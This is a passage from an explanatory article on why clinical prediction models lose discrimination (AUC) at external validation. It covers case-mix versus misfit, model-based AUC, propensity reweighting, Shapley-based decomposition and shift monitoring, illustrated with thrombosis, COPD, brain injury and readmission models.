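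The standard deviations come from a conference poster by Debray, Koffijberg and colleagues, *A framework for evaluating and distinguishing validity and generalization of prediction models*, which used a slightly different version of the model. The published paper gives 1.47 for the original cohort and 1.45 for primary care A, so the poster's values are meaningful only for comparing cohorts. The last two means are calculated from the paper's baseline table.

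The patients in Primary care A were very similar to those in the original study. The AUC was 0.03 lower, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.02, so chance could explain it. Calibration is more of a problem, because a predicted risk of 20% corresponded to an actual risk of about 13%. Fewer of the patients had a clot, even though their recorded characteristics were no milder.

In primary care B, 46% of patients had an abnormal D-dimer, compared with 69% originally. The model predicted the lower prevalence of the outcome almost exactly. Its AUC was slightly higher, as expected from the wider spread, but chance could also explain the difference. The calibration slope of 0.88 is less than two standard errors below 1. These results look like a covariate shift in which the model still fits.

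The secondary care cohort had the highest AUC and the worst calibration. Its mean linear predictor was well below the original study's, so its prevalence should have been lower too, but it was 23%. Patients with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 32%. The calibration slope of 1.12 suggests that the predictors also separated patients better than the original weights imply. When Debray and colleagues re-estimated the weights in this cohort, the weight for an abnormal D-dimer rose from 2.43 to 2.96, and the weight for a swollen calf rose from 1.15 to 1.42.

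Both the wider spread and the stronger predictors therefore helped raise the AUC from 0.79 to 0.85. If the AUC responds to them roughly as Austin and Steyerberg's bell-curve formula implies, the spread alone would have raised it to about 0.81, and the steeper slope would have added nearly 0.03. So part of the improvement arose because the model underestimates how strongly the predictors are related to the outcome in these patients.

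### The AUC a correct model would have

Comparing standard deviations shows which way the AUC should move but not how far. To estimate the size of the change, Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010) proposed benchmark values in *External validity of risk models*. Validators randomly draw a simulated outcome for every patient in the new cohort using the patient's predicted risk, so a patient with a predicted risk of 30% has the outcome in about 30% of the draws. They then calculate the AUC against the simulated outcomes. The benchmark is the average AUC over at least 100 repetitions. Because the model's predicted risks are correct for the simulated outcomes, the benchmark depends only on the case-mix.

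In 2016, van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues, in *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings*, introduced a measure that gives the same benchmark without simulation. This is the model-based AUC:

model-based AUC = [sum of pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) over ordered pairs with pᵢ > pⱼ] / [sum of pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) over all ordered pairs]

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the predicted risks of two different patients, and tied pairs count half in the numerator. If the predictions are right, pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) is the probability that patient i has the outcome and patient j doesn't. The denominator is therefore the expected number of pairs the AUC can use, and the numerator is the expected number in the right order. The formula does not use the observed outcomes.

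Take four patients with predicted risks of 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%.

| Pair | Only the higher-risk patient has the outcome | Only the lower-risk patient has it |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 40% | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| 70% and 20% | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| 70% and 10% | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 |
| 40% and 20% | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| 40% and 10% | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
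| 20% and 10% | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| Total | 2.47 | 0.47 |

The model-based AUC is 2.47/(2.47 + 0.47) = 0.84. For four patients with risks of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, the same calculation gives 1.89/(1.89 + 0.89) = 0.68. Both groups have an average risk of 35%, and therefore the same expected prevalence, but a perfectly accurate model would have a much lower AUC in the second group.

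Validators can now split the gap into two parts:

- case-mix part = original AUC − model-based AUC
- misfit part = model-based AUC − observed AUC

Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021), in *Model-Based ROC Curve*, illustrate this with a model that has one normally distributed predictor and an original AUC of 0.740. They then change the predictor's spread, its effect on the outcome, or both.

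| Change in the new cohort | Observed AUC | Model-based AUC | Case-mix part | Misfit part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictor half as spread out | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.099 | 0 |
| Predictor's effect half as strong | 0.641 | 0.740 | 0 | 0.099 |
| Both | 0.584 | 0.641 | 0.099 | 0.057 |

The second and third cohorts have the same AUC for opposite reasons, and the model-based AUC distinguishes them. However, the size of the misfit part depends on the case-mix. Halving the predictor's effect lowers the AUC by 0.099 by itself, but by only 0.057 when the patients are also more alike (last row), because the AUC is already lower. A small misfit part in a very uniform cohort therefore doesn't mean that the model is nearly right.

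### Choosing the baseline and checking the average risk

This split should start from the original AUC before correction for optimism, although the corrected AUC is the best baseline for most comparisons. An overfitted model's predictions are too extreme, which makes its model-based AUC too high. Suppose the original AUC was 0.80 before correction and 0.75 after it. In a new sample from the same population, the model-based AUC would be about 0.80 and the observed AUC about 0.75. If the split starts from 0.80, it correctly attributes the whole loss to misfit, here caused by overfitting. If it starts from 0.75, it shows a gain of 0.05 from case-mix and a loss of 0.05 from misfit, even though the population is the same.

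The split also misses errors that multiply everyone's odds by the same factor. In Sadatsafavi and colleagues' simulations, the observed and model-based curves nearly coincided whenever the predicted odds were a constant multiple of the true odds. They proved that a model is calibrated if the two curves match and the average predicted risk equals the observed rate. Validators should therefore report calibration-in-the-large, which compares average predicted risk with the observed rate, alongside the split.

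The preprint *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve* (Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau, 2020) includes an example with real patients from two trials in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease with periodic flare-ups. The researchers built two models on 1,074 patients from one trial and tested them on 832 from the other. For flare-ups of any severity, the model-based curve stayed close to the original one while the observed curve was lower, so they attributed the loss to misfit. For severe flare-ups, there was little sign of misfit. The original and observed AUCs were both 0.69, the model-based AUC was 0.71, and a test found no significant miscalibration. However, only 73 patients in the second trial had a severe flare-up, so the test could easily have missed some miscalibration.

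### Coronary models tested in clinical trials

Researchers tested 23 published models for acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and unstable angina) on patients from five large clinical trials, for a total of 28 validations. The median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original studies to 0.70 in the trials, losing about a quarter of its margin above 0.5. The median model-based AUC was 0.71, so by this measure about 0.05 of the fall was due to case-mix and only 0.01 to misfit. These are differences between medians, so they describe the group of models better than any one of them.

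The trials' narrower range of patients probably explains the case-mix part, but the models' predictions were still poor. The average error in predicted risk was about 40% of the outcome rate, and the median calibration slope was 0.84. When the misfit part is small, the model ranks patients about as well as its predictions imply it should, but the predictions can still be inaccurate.

*Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* shows that case-mix sometimes explains less of the fall than this. In its validations on trial data, the median loss was 30% in related cohorts and 55% in distantly related ones, but only 11% and 33% when measured against the model-based AUC. For a model with an original AUC of 0.80, the median loss in a related cohort would be a fall of 0.09, with about 0.06 from case-mix and 0.03 from misfit. In a distantly related cohort, the AUC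 would fall by about 0.17, with 0.10 from case-mix and 0.07 from misfit. Both the patients and the model's fit therefore seem to change in clinically different settings.

### MAGENTA: a wider spread and a lower AUC

MAGENTA predicts whether a patient admitted with a COPD flare-up will die in hospital. It uses age, temperature, blood pressure, three blood results and whether the patient needs a breathing tube. Morasert, Tanksinmankhong and colleagues (2026), in *The MAGENTA Model for Individual Prediction of In-Hospital Mortality*, tested it on 938 later admissions to the Thai hospital where it was developed.

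| | Original | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 923 | 938 |
| Died in hospital | 10.9% | 11.2% |
| Mean linear predictor | −2.84 | −2.54 |
| Standard deviation of the linear predictor | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Calibration slope | 1 (by construction) | 0.54 |

The membership AUC was 0.65, which Morasert and colleagues took as evidence of a moderate difference in case-mix. They concluded that case-mix probably drove the fall in AUC, with overfitting as a partial explanation. But the linear predictor varied more in the new cohort, which counts against that conclusion because a model that still fitted should then have had a higher AUC.

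The paper does not report a model-based AUC, but the bell-curve formula gives a rough estimate. With a standard deviation of 1.75, a calibrated model would have an AUC of about 0.89. Scaling up from the reported 0.82 instead gives about 0.85. The observed AUC was 0.75, so misfit lowered the AUC by at least 0.10, while the change in case-mix should have raised it slightly. With the slope of 0.54, the formula gives Φ(0.54 × 1.75/√2) = 0.75, which matches the observed AUC.

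A slope of 0.54 is a large error. When one patient's predicted odds of death are ten times another's, the real ratio is about 3.5. The model also predicted about 140 deaths when 105 occurred. The fall in AUC is only about two standard errors, so the calibration results are stronger evidence that something is wrong.

Overfitting is a plausible cause, since the original study had only 101 deaths and the model's developers did not shrink the weights to guard against it. Changes in the predictors may also have contributed. In the original cohort, patients who died had an average temperature 0.3°C higher than survivors and an average sodium level 1.3 mmol/L lower. In the new cohort, these differences were only 0.1°C and 0.3 mmol/L, and neither was statistically significant. The standard deviation of temperature among survivors also rose from 0.6 to 1.0°C. If temperature varied more without predicting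 death well, it would have both widened the spread of the linear predictor and lowered the slope. A wider spread can therefore come from noisier predictors as well as from more varied patients.

Missing data may have added noise too. Nearly half of the new admissions had no albumin result, compared with 35% originally. Morasert and colleagues filled in the missing values by multiple imputation. Leaving albumin out lowered the AUC to 0.71 but did not change the slope, so the imputed values are probably not the main cause of the misfit. Doctors were also using non-invasive ventilation more often, which may have changed the risk for patients with the same findings.

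### An unchanged AUC can hide misfit

When case-mix and misfit affect the AUC in opposite directions, it may stay the same. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, found several cases like this. They built a model that used age, movement responses and pupil reactions to predict death within six months of a brain injury. Its AUC was 0.71 in the original study, and they tested it in 14 other studies.

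The table shows five of the 14 studies. Relative spread is the standard deviation of the linear predictor in the new cohort divided by its standard deviation in the original cohort. The refitted AUC, another of Vergouwe and colleagues' benchmarks, is the AUC after re-estimating the model's weights on the new patients. The last column gives the p-value from the permutation test described below.

| Study | Relative spread | Observed AUC | Model-based AUC | Refitted AUC | Permutation p-value |
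|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| HIT I | 1.40 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| HIT II | 1.38 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| SKB | 1.26 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| APOE | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

In HIT I, the AUC was 0.72, almost the same as in the original cohort. But the patients were much more varied, and a model that fitted them should have reached 0.77. The AUC in SLIN was lower than in HIT I, but close to what a well-fitting model would reach with SLIN's narrower case-mix. In APOE, the predictors were far more informative than in the original cohort, so the part of the AUC difference due to misfit is negative.

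The refitted AUC shows how much of the lost AUC better weights could recover. In HIT II, the observed AUC was 0.08 below the model-based AUC. Re-estimating the weights would recover about half of that difference, but the rest would remain because age, movement and pupil reactions were less informative in those patients. In a small cohort, the refitted AUC is too high because the new weights are overfitted.

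Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues describe a related measure in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* (2019). They correct the predictions with the calibration intercept and slope, then calculate the model-based AUC from the corrected risks. They fitted a brain injury model to patients at 19 European centres, where its expected AUC was 0.85, and applied it to 36 centres elsewhere. The expected AUC there was 0.83 before correction and 0.78 after, which suggests a loss of 0.02 from case-mix and 0.05 from misfit. In simulations with 200 patients per centre, the typical error of this measure was 0.028, compared with 0.047 for the ordinary AUC. The measure is most useful when a study covers many small centres, because it estimates each centre's intercept and slope partly from the other centres.

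### The permutation test

Wang and Lee (2015), in *A Permutation Method to Assess Heterogeneity in External Validation*, tried to combine Debray and colleagues' first two steps in a single test. Researchers shuffle patients between the two cohorts, keeping the number with and without the outcome in each cohort the same. They rebuild the model on the shuffled original cohort, test it on the shuffled new one, and repeat this hundreds of times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffled AUCs that are lower than the AUC from the unshuffled cohorts. If it is below 0.05, Wang and Lee conclude that the cohorts differ and that the model may need revision before anyone uses it in the new population.

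The test improves on comparing two published AUCs because it allows for both chance and overfitting. Each shuffled model is built on the same number of patients as the original and tested on patients not used to build it. Wang and Lee applied the test to a set of 76 genes that predicts the spread of breast cancer. The AUC was 0.694 in the original data and 0.534 in another cohort. None of 100,000 shuffles gave an AUC as low as 0.534, so chance and ordinary overfitting are very unlikely to explain the drop.

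But a low p-value doesn't show why the AUC fell. In one of Nieboer and colleagues' simulations, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 only because the new patients were more alike than the original ones. The predictor's effect was unchanged, so the model was still correct. The test still rejected 18% of these samples when each cohort had 40 patients and 39% when each had 200. With larger cohorts, it would reject correct models even more often.

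The test also misses misfit when a wider case-mix offsets it. In another simulation, the predictor was 50% more spread out but its effect was a third weaker. The AUC stayed at 0.92 when it should have been 0.96, and the test rejected no more than 3% of the samples. In the real brain injury data, the test likewise found no problem in ten of the 14 studies, but Nieboer and colleagues judged that incorrect weights had a substantial influence in eight of those ten. Because the test checks only for a low AUC, it also can't detect a case like APOE.

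Nieboer and colleagues describe the test as wrong when it rejects a sound model because of case-mix. Strictly, the rejection was correct because the cohorts in their simulation did differ, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the model needs revision. A team with both sets of patient records can use the test to rule out chance, but can answer the more important question with the model-based AUC, which requires only one set.

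### Working from a published baseline table

Many original papers don't report the mean or spread of the linear predictor. If a model simply adds up its predictors, readers can calculate the mean exactly by multiplying each weight by the predictor's average. For the original thrombosis cohort, this gives

−5.02 + 0.71 × 0.36 + 0.76 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.06 + 0.42 × 0.14 + 0.67 × 0.85 + 0.53 × 0.20 + 1.15 × 0.43 + 2.43 × 0.69 = −1.75

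The spread is harder to estimate from a baseline table, because the table doesn't show how the predictors are correlated. If we ignore the correlations and add up each predictor's contribution to the variance, b²p(1 − p), the standard deviations for the four thrombosis cohorts are 1.38, 1.35, 1.42 and 1.41. These correctly show a slightly narrower spread in primary care A and a wider one in the other two cohorts, but the estimated increase is about 3% in both, compared with 7% and 8% in the patient records.

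Debray and colleagues suggest reconstructing the original patients' data by using correlations from the validation cohort in place of the missing ones. They warn that this can hide real differences between the cohorts, because it assumes that the same characteristics occur together in both.

Estimating the standard deviation from the original AUC is less reliable. The bell-curve formula gives 1.14 for an AUC of 0.79, but the published value was 1.47. One reason is that the D-dimer result has such a large weight that it splits the patients' scores into two groups instead of a bell curve. A validator who used 1.14 as the baseline would wrongly conclude that all the new cohorts were much more varied than the original.

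A baseline table alone can suggest which way the AUC should move, especially if the predictors with large weights differ clearly between the cohorts. But checking whether the model still fits requires the new patients' outcomes and predicted risks.

### Predictors that nobody recorded

All these methods define case-mix by the recorded variables, so if the cohorts differ in something unrecorded that affects the outcome, the difference appears as misfit. Debray and colleagues think this happened in secondary care, where important predictors missing from the model may have raised the risk for patients with the same findings.

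In a made-up example, a model predicts risk from a blood marker alone. Frailty also affects the risk, but nobody records it. Frail patients make up 20% of the original cohort and 60% of the new one. In both cohorts, the marker is raised in 30% of frail patients and 30% of the others.

| | Risk if not frail | Risk if frail | Average risk, original cohort | Average risk, new cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
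| Marker raised | 20% | 50% | 26% | 38% |
| Marker normal | 4% | 14% | 6% | 10% |

The model predicts risks of 26% and 6%, which are now far too low. Yet only the mix of patients has changed, and the risk for each combination of marker and frailty is the same as before. Calibration-in-the-large is about 0.56 and the slope is still 1. The observed and model-based AUCs are both 0.70, as in the original cohort, so the split shows no problem. A membership model would detect the higher prevalence but not the reason for it.

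Worse treatment at the new hospital could produce the same figures as frailer patients. To tell these explanations apart, validators need to know how the patients reached the hospital and how doctors there treat them, or to measure frailty in at least some patients.

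## How can the gap be divided among its causes?

A team with individual patient records from both cohorts can estimate how much of an AUC gap comes from differences in patient mix by weighting the original patients to resemble the new ones and recalculating the original AUC. This doesn't require assuming that the model's predicted risks are correct. Other methods divide the drop in performance further, among variables or groups of patients. Machine-learning researchers developed most of these methods for accuracy or average error, but much of the reasoning also applies to the AUC.

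### Reweighting the original patients

The calculation has five steps:

1. Pool the two cohorts and label each patient as original or new.
2. Fit a membership model that estimates, from the predictors X alone, the probability e(X) that a patient comes from the new cohort.
3. Give each original patient the weight w = e(X)/(1 − e(X)), which is the odds of coming from the new cohort.
4. Recalculate the AUC among the original patients, using their observed outcomes and counting each pair by the product of its two weights.
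5. Split the gap into two parts:
   - case-mix part = original AUC − reweighted AUC
   - remainder = reweighted AUC − new AUC

Suppose a model's only predictor is a comorbidity. It predicts a risk of 20% for patients who have the comorbidity and 2% for the rest, and both predictions match the true risks in the original cohort. At the new hospital, the comorbidity is twice as common, and the true risks are 15% for patients who have it and 5% for the rest.

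| | Original | Original, reweighted | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the comorbidity | 300 | 600 | 600 |
| Of these, with the outcome | 60 (20%) | 120 (20%) | 90 (15%) |
| Patients without the comorbidity | 700 | 400 | 400 |
| Of these, with the outcome | 14 (2%) | 8 (2%) | 20 (5%) |
| AUC | 0.776 | 0.694 | 0.623 |

The pooled data contain 600 new and 300 original patients with the comorbidity, so each of the original ones gets a weight of 600/300 = 2. Each original patient without it gets a weight of 400/700 = 0.57. The middle column therefore combines the new hospital's mix of patients with the original hospital's risks. Case mix accounts for 0.082 of the 0.153 gap, and the remainder is 0.071.

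The model-based AUC would also be 0.694 here, because the predictions were exactly right in the original cohort. If they had been wrong, the reweighted AUC would be the better guide, since it uses observed outcomes. The original patients should not include anyone whose data the developers used to build the model. Otherwise overfitting inflates both the original and the reweighted AUC, and this inflation becomes part of the remainder.

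The membership model must leave out the outcome. If it were included, the weighted original cohort would match the new one in both its mix of patients and the outcomes for each kind of patient. The remainder would then always be zero, however badly the prediction model fitted the new cohort. A team that only wants to measure how different two cohorts are should include the outcome.

Case-mix can also change a model's average error. In an example with artificial data, *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) reports a mean squared error of 0.47 in the original population and 0.74 in the new one. The error is higher only because patients whose outcomes are hard to predict are more common in the new population.

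Including variables in the membership model that the prediction model doesn't use can shrink the remainder. In the earlier frailty example, the AUC was the same in both cohorts, but the predicted risks were too low in the new one. If both hospitals had recorded frailty, a membership model that included it would have given frail original patients more weight. The weighted outcome rate in the original cohort would have risen from 12% to 18%, the same as in the new cohort, so the team could have attributed the miscalibration to frailty.

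### Overlap and extreme weights

Reweighting works only for kinds of patients that appear in both cohorts, a condition statisticians call overlap or positivity. If the original study excluded people on dialysis, no weighting can show how the model would have ranked them.

Patients who are merely rare in the original cohort cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 original patients had the comorbidity, compared with 600 of the 1,000 new ones. Each of the 20 would get a weight of 30, and everyone else would get 0.41. If four of the 20 had the outcome, they would carry 94% of the total weight among patients with the outcome. The effective sample size would be 55, compared with 700 in the first example.

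Researchers often cap extreme weights. A cap of 10 would raise the effective sample size from 55 to 166, but only 33% of the weighted patients would have the comorbidity, instead of 60%. Some of the case-mix effect would therefore stay in the remainder of the gap, making the model look worse than it is.

Researchers can also model the outcome instead of membership. They fit a new risk model to the original patients, apply it to the new patients, and calculate the AUC that the published model would have if the predicted risks were correct. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) derives the AUC in a target population both ways. Modelling the outcome avoids extreme weights, but it still requires overlap between the two groups of patients. If a kind of patient is absent from the original data, the new risk model has to extrapolate, and researchers can't spot this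 from large weights, as they could with weighting.

### Why the order matters

The calculation above changed the mix of patients first and the risks second. A team can also change the risks first, by weighting the new patients to resemble the original ones. This combines the original mix with the new hospital's risks and gives an AUC of 0.643 in the example.

| Order | Part from case-mix | Part from changed risks |
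|---|---|---|
| Mix first, then risks | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Risks first, then mix | 0.020 | 0.133 |
| Average of the two | 0.051 | 0.102 |

Case-mix accounts for more than half of the gap if it is changed before the risks, and about an eighth if it is changed after them. The share of patients with the comorbidity affects the AUC more under the original risks, because those patients are then ten times as likely to have the outcome as patients without it, compared with three times as likely under the new risks.

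Both answers are correct, but to different questions. Weighting the original patients estimates what the AUC would have been if the original hospital had treated the new hospital's kind of patient, while weighting the new patients estimates what it would be if the new hospital treated the original kind. Saying that "case-mix explains half the drop" therefore means little unless the study reports which group was weighted.

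### Eight thrombosis models in 12 datasets

The best test of this approach on real patients is *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, by de Jong, Hoogland and colleagues (2023). They validated eight models for deep vein thrombosis in 12 datasets and calculated propensity-weighted AUCs, where propensity is the probability of belonging to a particular cohort. After weighting, the AUCs varied less between datasets, so differences in case-mix explained part of the original variation.

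In an earlier talk on the same set of models, *Propensity-based standardization methods for prediction model research*, Debray weighted the patients in each validation dataset to resemble the development cohort, which corresponds to changing the risks first. The models ranged from one that used only the D-dimer result to the eight-predictor model discussed throughout this article. Weighting hardly changed the average AUC of any model. Case-mix explained most of the variation between datasets for the D-dimer model, but not for models with two or more predictors.

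The result for the smallest model is easy to understand because its AUC depends heavily on the proportion of patients with an abnormal D-dimer. Its published weights give a risk of 31% for an abnormal result and 3% for a normal one. If those risks were correct in every cohort, the AUC would be 0.67 in the original study, where 69% of patients have an abnormal result, and 0.76 in one of the primary care cohorts, where 46% do. In a larger model, other predictors also affect how patients are ranked, and their weights may not hold in every dataset.

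The talk's membership model included the outcome as well as the predictors, which is risky because a flexible enough model would then count real changes in risk as case-mix. But the model does need to be flexible. In de Jong and colleagues' simulations, the weighted AUC was unbiased only when the membership model allowed for non-linear effects and the cohorts overlapped. A logistic regression with only linear terms can miss, for example, that a new cohort has more of both the youngest and the oldest patients.

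### Comparing the patients both cohorts share

When overlap is poor, researchers can limit the comparison of risks to the kinds of patient that are reasonably common in both cohorts. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) does this by weighting both cohorts. If the cohorts are the same size, each original patient gets the weight e(X) and each new patient gets 1 − e(X). These weights are probabilities, so none can exceed 1. In the example with only 20 comorbid patients, the original cohort's effective sample size would be about 910 instead of 55.

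The gap then has three parts: a change in mix from the original cohort to the shared patients, a change in risks among the shared patients, and a change in mix from the shared patients to the new cohort. In the first comorbidity example, 44% of the shared patients have the comorbidity, and the AUC falls from 0.776 to 0.748 with the first change, to 0.645 with the second, and to 0.623 with the third. The two changes in mix together account for 0.05 of the gap, and the change in risks accounts for 0.10. This split is close to the average of the two orders above.

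Separating the two changes in mix can show whether the original data contained the difficult patients. Cai and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts employment from census data. When they trained it only on people aged 25 or under, most of its loss in performance in the general population came in the last part, from people unlike those in the training data. When the training data included older people but over-represented young ones, more of the loss came in the first part.

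The researchers also created a change in risk by leaving out an important predictor. A model trained in West Virginia without information on education was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between predictors and outcome. After the researchers added education to the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

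The shared patients provide good overlap but may not resemble the patients at either hospital. In the example with 20 comorbid patients, only 6% of the shared patients would have the comorbidity, compared with 60% of the new hospital's patients. Comparing risks among the shared patients would therefore provide little information about most patients at the new hospital.

### Dividing the loss among variables

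A hospital may want to know whether the drop in AUC comes from its patients' ages, their vital signs or the way it treats them. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The graph breaks the data into mechanisms, such as the distribution of age, the vital signs of people of a given age, and the risk of death for people with given characteristics.

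The method switches mechanisms from the original hospital's version to the new hospital's in every combination, and uses weights to estimate the model's performance under each one. A mechanism's contribution depends on which others have already been switched, as in the two-part example, so the researchers average it over all possible orders. The average is called a Shapley value, after a rule in game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. The values add up to the total change in performance, and a mechanism that did not change between the hospitals has a value of zero.

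With two mechanisms, the Shapley values are the averages in the last row of the order table, 0.051 and 0.102. Five mechanisms have 32 combinations to evaluate and 20 have more than a million, so researchers use approximations for large graphs.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts death in intensive care, trained at four hospitals in the American Midwest and tested on 250 patients from four in the South. They had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew that age should matter. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, was 0.0366 worse in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of that, or 29.5%, to age. When they later added older patients to the training data, the gap shrank by 36.6%.

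Those figures agree reasonably well, but nobody knows the correct share for age or for any other mechanism in these data. The shares must also be imprecise, because only 250 patients were from the South. The causal graph came partly from earlier research on the same database, and the researchers had to assume that it was right. In a simulation, they gave the method a graph with the arrow between predictor and outcome reversed, and it divided the loss between different mechanisms.

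### Finding the patients with the largest losses

An average can hide a serious problem in one group of patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SHIFT to look for such groups. The user chooses the smallest subgroup worth knowing about, such as 5% of patients, and the largest acceptable loss of performance.

SHIFT then works in two stages. The first stage uses part of the data to find the subgroup in which the model's performance seems to have fallen most, and tests that subgroup on the rest of the data, where a chance pattern is unlikely to recur. It does this separately for losses due to a change in the predictors and losses due to a change in risk. If either test finds an excessive loss, the second stage checks whether a change in one variable, or a small set of variables, could explain it.

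One of the tests used a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmission. The researchers trained it on 7,468 records from an academic hospital and applied it to 6,515 records from a safety-net hospital, which treats many poor and uninsured patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average. In a subgroup containing 41.8% of the safety-net hospital's records, it fell by 15.4%. Multiplying the subgroup's share of the records by its loss gives 6.4%, so this group may account for roughly the entire average loss.

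The number of emergency department visits was SHIFT's leading explanation for both the change in the predictors and the change in risk. When one variable explains both changes, its definition may have changed. The researchers checked how each hospital's data had been assembled and found that the two hospitals had extracted the count differently. After they corrected this, the subgroup's loss from the change in predictors was no longer statistically significant.

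A difference in recording has this double effect because it changes both how common a given value is and the risk it indicates. Suppose one hospital counts only visits to its own emergency department and another also counts visits elsewhere. Even if the two hospitals had identical patients, a recorded count of three would be more common at the second hospital and indicate a lower risk there. A validator who saw only the AUCs might have attributed the gap to the safety-net hospital's poorer patients.

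SHIFT's results still need a check like the one these researchers made. In its second stage, SHIFT lists any variable that the test fails to rule out as a sufficient explanation for the loss. With a small dataset, the test can rule out very few variables, so the list may include some that have nothing to do with the loss. The first stage can also miss real losses. In a simulation with 8,000 patients per hospital, it detected a change in risk within a subgroup 56% of the time, compared with 26% and 6% for two other methods. Because SHIFT measured accuracy at a fixed cut-off, the readmission model's AUC may have changed by a different amount.

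### Detecting a shift and explaining a loss

Many hospitals monitor their models with tests that only detect changes in the data. These tests don't need outcomes, which may take months to arrive, but they can flag a harmless change or miss a damaging one.

Large samples make trivial differences easy to detect. If the mean age is 64.0 at one hospital and 64.3 at another, with a standard deviation of 18 years and 100,000 patients at each, the difference is highly significant (p ≈ 0.0002) but would barely affect any model's AUC.

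Conversely, a test that looks only at predictors can't detect a change that affects only risk. In the first section's concept shift example, the AUC fell although the marker was equally common in both cohorts, so comparing the marker between them would have shown no difference.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) measured how often alarms and harm fail to coincide. They used two neural networks that read chest X-rays and altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the contrast. One test compared the networks' internal representations, the numbers that a network computes just before its final layer, and raised an alarm in 97% of cases. Another compared the networks' outputs and raised an alarm in 52%.

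To test whether an alarm implies harm, the researchers changed the networks' internal representations only in directions that the final layer ignores. The predictions stayed the same to more than 12 decimal places, yet the representation test raised an alarm all six times, while the output test raised none. In two other networks, they added a constant to every linear predictor, which left the AUC unchanged but made the predicted risks less accurate. The output test detected all four of the larger changes, and the representation test detected none.

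The best warning sign also depended on the kind of harm. The average change in predicted probability best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen. But when it was used to predict the loss of AUC, its errors were 63% larger than those from assuming the average loss seen with other kinds of image change. The representation test's errors in predicting AUC loss were 43% smaller than that baseline's. A hospital may therefore need a different monitor depending on whether it mainly wants to protect its model's ranking of patients or the accuracy of its predicted risks.

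These were artificial changes to images, and the two main networks had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. That weakens the comparison of warning signs. The low AUCs matter less for the harmless changes, because the researchers repeated that test in the two other networks, which had AUCs of about 0.77, and got the same result.

A similar mismatch occurs in real hospital data. Subasri and colleagues compared their model's outputs over time at the Toronto hospitals and found no overall shift for the COVID-19 pandemic, although a 14-day moving window detected one in April 2020, during the first wave. The detector also flagged the change in BNP testing, which lowered the model's AUC by 0.26 among patients with diseases of the nervous system. Some of the patient subgroups may be small, so the size of such a drop is uncertain.

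### What the data can't settle

Even a precise split doesn't show why the risks changed. Butler and colleagues give a fictional example of a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment there gives different readings from the first hospital's for the same patient. The researchers see that the predictors have different distributions and try reweighting, but this doesn't help, because the remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

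Different treatment, an unrecorded characteristic or a different selection of patients could each produce the same unexplained part of the gap. To choose among these explanations, a team needs information from outside the two datasets, such as readings from both hospitals' monitors on the same patients.

Butler and colleagues recommend drawing a causal graph that includes the hospital as a node, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism differs between sites. In their sepsis example, an arrow runs from the hospital to the recorded vital signs. If the second hospital also gave antibiotics earlier, the graph would need another arrow from the hospital to the outcome. The graph shows the team what to check, but it doesn't prove either explanation. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that such graphs are often incomplete or wrong.

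The table shows what different conclusions require.

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The recorded predictors differ between the cohorts | Predictors from both cohorts and enough patients |
| Matching the recorded predictors would remove part of the gap | Overlap, an accurate membership model and a stated direction of weighting |
| The AUC at a new hospital will be 0.70, before any outcomes are known | Overlap, and the same risk for given predictors at both hospitals |
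| Differences in age caused 30% of the loss | A correct causal graph |
| Different treatment caused the remainder | Evidence against differences in measurement, selection and unrecorded characteristics |

The weights for the prediction in the third row need only the new hospital's predictors, so a team could calculate them before using the model on anyone. The prediction also assumes that patients with the same predictors have the same risk at both hospitals, which Ulichney and Coston note can't be tested directly with the data available at that stage. Overlap is at least partly testable. Once the new hospital's outcomes are known, the remainder measures how far the assumption about risk was wrong.

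## What should be done and reported once the cause is known?

The right response to an AUC gap depends on its cause, and often the model needs no change.

| Cause | Response | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Different outcome definition or data extraction | Correct the data and repeat the validation | May return to near the original |
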